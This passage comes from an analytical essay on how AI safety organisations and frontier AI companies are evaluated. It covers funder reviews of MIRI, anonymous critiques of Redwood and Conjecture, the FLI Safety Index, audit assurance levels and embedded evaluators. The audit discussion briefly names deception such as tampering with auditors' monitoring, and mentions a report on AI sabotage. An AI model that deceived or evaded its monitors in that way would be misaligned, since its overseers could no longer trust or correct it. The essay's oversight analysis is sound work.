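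An organisation with nothing to show might make the same prediction, so the prediction doesn't count in MIRI's favour either. It would have been more useful alongside a different test that MIRI expected to pass. The foundation said it saw no compelling alternative to its existing methods, which included long conversations with MIRI's staff.

One donor who had talked to MIRI's researchers for several years thought the comparison with a graduate student was quite unfair. The donor argued that stating a new problem precisely can be most of the work, and that progress is much easier in an established field. The review also left out a paper on the foundations of game theory that the donor admired. The foundation wanted to avoid older work partly because Paul Christiano, one of its advisers, might have helped to write it. That was a sensible precaution against a conflict of interest, but it may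 have excluded some of MIRI's better work.

The same donor thought MIRI explained its ideas poorly. Another person left a MIRI workshop understanding ideas that they could describe at a party but couldn't write up. If much of what MIRI knew existed only in conversation, reviewers who mainly read papers would have missed it. So would the AI developers who were eventually supposed to use it, which would be a problem for the theory of change as well as for the review.

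### Why the funder gave more a year later

The foundation gave MIRI $500,000 despite its doubts about the research. It was unsure of its own assessment and credited MIRI with describing the alignment problem in detail when few others were doing so. Part of the money was to thank MIRI's senior staff for their time on the review.

The funder expected to renew the grant after a year, but wrote that it was unlikely to keep renewing support two to three years later unless it saw a stronger case that the research was valuable. That could include a more convincing argument for the research, impressive results from MIRI's newer work on machine learning, or some other new benefit. This was a loose exit criterion because it established when the decision would be made and who would make it, but left "stronger" open to almost any interpretation.

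In 2017 Open Philanthropy gave MIRI $3.75 million over three years, mainly because a machine learning researcher had very positively reviewed its work on "logical induction", which MIRI had presented in person in 2016. The researcher had an outstanding reputation and an interest in AI safety, and Open Philanthropy had not previously found anyone comparable who was so enthusiastic. Open Philanthropy had also made more grants in the field by then, so it worried less that a large one would look like a special endorsement.

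On balance, its advisers' opinions still left the foundation sceptical of MIRI's research. It had become more confident only that the research had a "nontrivial chance" of being extremely valuable. A funder can reasonably pay for a small chance of a large benefit. But the claim that such a chance exists is much harder to disprove than the claim that the research is probably useful, because it is compatible with a long run of disappointing papers.

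One expert's enthusiasm is also limited evidence, because a funder that consults enough good researchers will probably find one who loves the work. The new grant committed money beyond the in-depth reassessment of MIRI that the foundation had planned for 2018. MIRI gave up its main research programme in 2020, but that programme was mostly private work done after the 2016 reviews, so its failure doesn't show whether the reviewers were right.

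### Two anonymous critiques

In 2023 two people using the name Omega began publishing critiques of AI safety organisations. One was a technical researcher with more than four years' experience in the field, and the other had a non-technical background. They chose organisations that had received more than $10 million a year and little outside evaluation. They compared the research with good academic work and with what other safety groups had produced for less money. They also considered management, working conditions and conflicts of interest.

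The first critique was about Redwood Research, which had received just over $21 million. About a third of this paid for a shared office that other organisations used. The critics liked some of Redwood's papers but thought it had produced too little for the money. They estimated that Redwood had 3.5 times the yearly funding of an academic alignment centre at Berkeley but had not produced 3.5 times as much research. They also reported burnout and sudden dismissals, and thought Redwood had too few senior machine learning researchers. One of the two chief executives of Redwood's main funder sat on Redwood's board, and the critics feared that ties like this had weakened the funder's scrutiny of Redwood.

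Redwood's chief executive agreed that the organisation had published too little and grown too fast, called this an unforced error, and said two people at the funder had warned about it several times. But Redwood rejected the claim that it hadn't understood earlier research on adversarial training, saying it had read the literature and consulted experts before starting.

An outside adviser to that project added that any ambitious project can look doomed in hindsight. The adviser thought Redwood had chosen a good problem but had taken several months to learn what it should have learned in one or two. This useful information about implementation failure came out only because someone had published a critique.

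The second critique, of Conjecture, was much more hostile. Conjecture was a London start-up that had raised about $10 million and grown to at least 22 employees in under two years. The critics thought its research was poor, with unclear hypotheses and selective evidence, and could not see how it would balance profit with safety. They advised most people to work elsewhere. Based on confidential sources, they also accused Conjecture's leaders of misrepresenting the company to outsiders.

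Conjecture agreed that its research output had been weak and pointed out that it had already said so publicly. It called the article a hit piece and said it couldn't answer accusations when the critics had hidden the details. It also believed most of the material came from confidential discussions with funders in 2022. The critics denied this and said more than 90 per cent came from public information and their own impressions. The critics made some corrections, but readers couldn't check who was right about the private sources.

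### What anonymity gained and cost

The critics believed that signing their names would hurt them professionally, which is plausible in a small field where a few funders support many of the employers. One person used a new, anonymous account to object to the critics' anonymity, and a commenter noted that this supported the critics' fears.

Anonymity probably made the critiques possible, but readers couldn't find out whether the critics worked for a competitor or had been turned down for a job. The critics warned readers not to assume they were unbiased. Possible bias matters more for the claims about people's character than for the comparison of budgets and papers, which anyone can check.

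The objector suggested that a small panel of trusted people could check anonymous critics' credentials and interests. The panel could then publish any conflicts of interest without naming the critics. It could also speak to the confidential sources, which would help with the accusations that Conjecture could not answer.

The Redwood critique took at least 50 hours to write, according to Omega. That is little time to spend reviewing an organisation that had received $21 million, and the critique led Redwood to make admissions that donors could use. But the critics could judge only the research they had seen, and much of Redwood's research was unpublished.

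### Counting new researchers

The results of a training programme are easier to measure than those of a research agenda. AI Safety Camp puts newcomers into teams that work on a research project with a mentor for a few weeks. The organisers commissioned Arb Research to evaluate the camp. In *Impact Assessment of AI Safety Camp*, Arb concluded that the camp's largest contribution was probably to bring in researchers who would not otherwise have joined the field.

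Outside reviewers of AI Safety Camp surveyed participants, tracked what they did afterwards, and estimated that 5 to 10 per cent plausibly became AI safety researchers. At a similar rate, a later edition with 130 participants would produce about 7 to 13 researchers. The organisers' fundraising appeal, *This might be the last AI Safety Camp*, cited a preliminary estimate of one new researcher for every $12,000 to $30,000.

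The hardest part is knowing what participants would have done without the camp. People who apply to a safety camp are already interested in the subject. If half of the researchers in the estimate would have found another way into the field, the cost of each additional researcher would be $24,000 to $60,000. A survey can ask participants, but they may not know, and grateful ones may give the camp too much credit.

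When the camp has more good applicants than places, it could test this better by choosing at random among those it finds equally promising, then comparing the careers of those who got in and those who didn't. Few alignment organisations have such a natural comparison group, though the numbers would be small, so the organisers might have to combine several years.

The evaluators had ties to the camp. Holton and Yagudin disclosed that Arb's directors had attended it and had friends in the community, though they said Holton's investigation was independent. The organisers also paid for the study and could comment on a draft. These ties are a reason for caution, but the evaluation might not have happened without the organisers' funding, because nobody else had offered to pay for one.

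Critics also disliked using the number of recruits as a measure. A few researchers probably produce most of the valuable work, so one excellent recruit might be worth more than ten average ones. More researchers also doesn't mean less danger if some of them go on to make AI more capable.

### Grading the companies

The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers nine AI companies. The institute is a nonprofit that campaigns to reduce large-scale risks, especially from AI. It collected evidence on 37 indicators in six areas, mostly from public documents, until 3 June 2026. It also sent the companies 35 questions, and five companies answered.

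Seven experts then graded the companies. They included Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the standard AI textbook, and David Krueger, a machine learning professor. Each graded only the areas they knew about and decided how much weight to give each indicator. The institute averaged their grades for each area, then averaged the six area scores. An A counts as 4 points, a C as 2 and an F as 0.

| Company | Overall score | Information sharing | Existential safety |
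|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 2.66 | B+ | D+ |
| OpenAI | 2.28 | B− | D+ |
| Google DeepMind | 2.01 | B− | D |
| Meta | 1.32 | D+ | F |
| Z.ai | 0.88 | D | F |
| Alibaba Cloud | 0.87 | D | F |
| xAI | 0.65 | D | F |
| DeepSeek | 0.47 | D− | F |
| Mistral | 0.33 | D− | F |

Anthropic came first with a C+. The institute gives OpenAI's overall grade as a C in one place and a C+ in another.

"Existential safety" is the area closest to a theory of change, because it covers a company's strategy for controlling AI that matches or exceeds human abilities. The experts found that even the three leading companies had no explicit strategy. Those companies scored above the rest mainly because they had done more research and supported outside researchers more. Some experts also questioned whether interpretability could be a company's main safety strategy, since "detection is not prevention". This is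 a fair objection to the assumption that finding a dangerous model will lead to preventing harm.

The experts also reported that no company had run a controlled trial to see whether its current flagship model helped people cause harm, and that almost none had an independent review of its safety tests. OpenAI disclosed that its staff had been using the model widely for some time before outsiders finished testing it, which is a problem if a model can be dangerous inside the company.

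### Does the index reward disclosure?

All three leading companies got their best grade for information sharing and their worst for existential safety. Ten of the 37 indicators are about information sharing, and one of them is whether the company answered the institute's own survey. Another is whether it endorsed a call to prohibit superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be safe. A company could endorse that call without making any model safer.

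The effect on the ranking is smaller than this suggests, because information sharing counts for only a sixth of the overall score. Leaving it out and averaging the other five letter grades lowers each of the three leaders' scores by between 0.1 and 0.2 points and doesn't change their order.

Disclosure also affects the other areas, because experts can give credit only for work they know about. The Future of Life Institute acknowledges that it often can't distinguish poor transparency from poor safety, and that it has to assume companies' official reports are true. A company that does ordinary tests and describes them well could easily get a better grade than one that tests its models thoroughly but publishes little.

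The index is still useful, because it gives companies a reason to publish more and readers can compare the grades with more than 80 pages of evidence. The experts were also willing to mark down open companies, and they criticised Anthropic for retreating from its promise to pause. But a C+ is based on what a company has let people see, so a higher grade in the next edition could mean that its practices are safer or just that its documentation is better.

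### Why access matters

Most people who assess AI models have the same access as ordinary users. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, argue that publishing more documents won't solve this, because some of the most important details are legitimately secret and need an expert to interpret them. Other industries have auditors who examine secret records and publish a conclusion. Brundage and colleagues want the same for AI, and describe four levels of assurance that an audit could provide:

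| Level | Length | What auditors can examine | What they could still miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, limited | Weeks to a few months | One system, with several versions of its model and a few internal documents | Gaps between documents and practice, and systems nobody told them about | $300,000 to $600,000 |
| 2, moderate | Months or more | Some of the models' inner workings, records of decisions, and staff in several departments | Problems in areas they didn't sample, and long-running concealment | $1 million or more |
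| 3, high | Several years | All models, relevant staff and decisions | Very sophisticated deception, such as tampering with the auditors' monitoring | Several million dollars a year |
| 4, very high | Continuous | Everything, including the hardware, with surprise inspections | Completely new ways of cheating | Several million dollars a year |

Auditors at the first level mostly have to believe what the company tells them. Auditors at the second level also rerun some of the company's tests and check whether it followed its own rules. Only the third and fourth levels are designed to catch a company that is trying to deceive its auditors, and Brundage and colleagues thought neither was feasible yet. They recommended the first level for all developers of the most capable models, and the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. They counted METR's review of an Anthropic report on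 sabotage by AI among the first audits at the first level.

They also warn that auditors can assess one model correctly and still misjudge the company. A developer might have a well-safeguarded public product and a much less restricted version that only its staff use. An auditor who tests only the public product could accurately report that it is safe and miss the greater danger from the internal version.

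Audits have failed badly in other industries. Enron's auditors, for example, overlooked enormous problems before the energy company collapsed. Auditors who depend on a few large clients have a reason to be lenient, so Brundage and colleagues want auditors to disclose their financial ties and, at the third level, want someone other than the company to pay them. Several of the authors work for organisations that assess AI models, so they may gain if companies accept the proposal. Someone else should probably set the standards, though this conflict of interest is no reason to reject the proposal.

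They recommend that an auditor count it against a company if it refuses access without a good reason. This would also help with the problem of missing evidence in process tracing.

### Evaluators inside the companies

Two companies have since given outside reviewers access. Anthropic announced its arrangement in *An update on independent evaluators* (October 2026), and OpenAI followed with *Our first phase of embedded assessments* (November 2026).

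| | Anthropic | OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Evaluators | Six members of METR's staff | Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire |
| What they can see | Much of what an employee can see | What they need for a scope agreed with each organisation |
| What they can publish | Their own reports, which Anthropic can't veto | Their own reports |
| What the company can hold back | Narrow redactions | Confidential information, and it can ask for a delay |

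Anthropic's other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

Anthropic compared METR's staff to the examiners whom regulators place inside large banks. The comparison fits what METR's staff can see, but bank examiners have legal authority to be there. METR is there at Anthropic's invitation, which the company can withdraw. An evaluator who wants to stay may also soften a criticism without being asked.

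If no evaluator's agreed scope at OpenAI includes the models that only staff use, four good reports could all leave out the same danger. METR is working at both companies, which lets it compare them, but any blind spot it has would affect both sets of findings.

Redactions are sometimes necessary, since a report on how to get past a filter could help criminals. Readers can still learn something from a redacted report if the evaluator marks every cut and says what kind of information is missing and whether it changes the conclusion. A company that asks for a delay could publish the date it first received the report.

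The arrangements were less than two months old in early December, so it is too soon to judge them by their results. These evaluators could fairly easily answer some of the questions that outsiders can't, such as whether Anthropic's six-week delay was real and how far its red-teaming fell short of its alignment goal.

### What the law makes companies publish

California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to publish a safety framework. When they release a new frontier model, they must also publish a summary of their catastrophic risk assessment and say how far outside evaluators were involved. If they make an important change to the framework, they must publish the new version and their reasons within 30 days. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements for publishing safety plans.

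The European Union relies more on reports to its regulator. Developers must publish a summary of the data they used to train a model. Those that sign the EU's voluntary code of practice send their full safety framework and model reports to the AI Office, and publish summaries only when needed to deal with serious risks.

According to Brundage and colleagues, the EU's code fully covers misuse and unintended behaviour by AI, while the California and New York laws cover them only partly. Neither state law covers harms such as emotional dependence on AI. Illinois goes further than the other two states in one respect, because its SB 315 requires independent audits, as the Future of Life Institute notes.

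California's rule about changes gives outsiders a public record of when and why a company revised its plan, which is one of the features they need. But a company can satisfy all of these rules without explaining how its safety research is supposed to prevent a catastrophe. The laws also apply only to developers of large models, so they don't affect a nonprofit like MIRI or Redwood.

### Did anyone test whether the work lowers risk?

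The table shows how far each effort got with the five things an outsider can check.

| Effort | Is the account coherent? | Did they do the work? | Did promised results arrive? | Do the causal links hold? | Was the final result achieved? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 review of MIRI | Yes | Yes, for five pieces of work | No, MIRI had promised little that was specific | Expert opinion only | No |
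| 2023 critiques | Partly | Yes, for published work | Partly, for Redwood | No | No |
| AI Safety Camp evaluation | Partly | Yes | Yes, as a count of new researchers | Partly, for the first link | No |
| AI Safety Index | Yes | Partly, from companies' own accounts | Partly, for broken promises | Expert opinion only | No |
| First-level audit | Partly | Yes, for one system | Partly | No | No |
| Embedded evaluators | Possible | Possible | Possible | Possible for some links | No |

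The 2016 reviewers came closest to testing whether an organisation's research lowers risk, because they asked whether solving MIRI's research problems would help. But they relied on their own judgement, and had no examples of anyone using the research to make an AI system safer. The camp's evaluators measured an effect, but only on the number of researchers.

Even a perfect audit of a company would not show whether its safety team's theory of change works. An auditor might confirm that a model is well guarded when its safeguards came mostly from ordinary engineering and the team's research contributed nothing. To find out whether the research helped, the auditor would have to check whether it affected particular decisions.

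An embedded evaluator could take a company's last ten decisions about releasing a model, look for every case in which interpretability research changed the outcome, and use process tracing to check each one. If the research had changed three of the ten decisions, the interpretability team would have good evidence for the middle of its theory of change. If it had changed none, donors and managers would have a reason to ask what the research was for.
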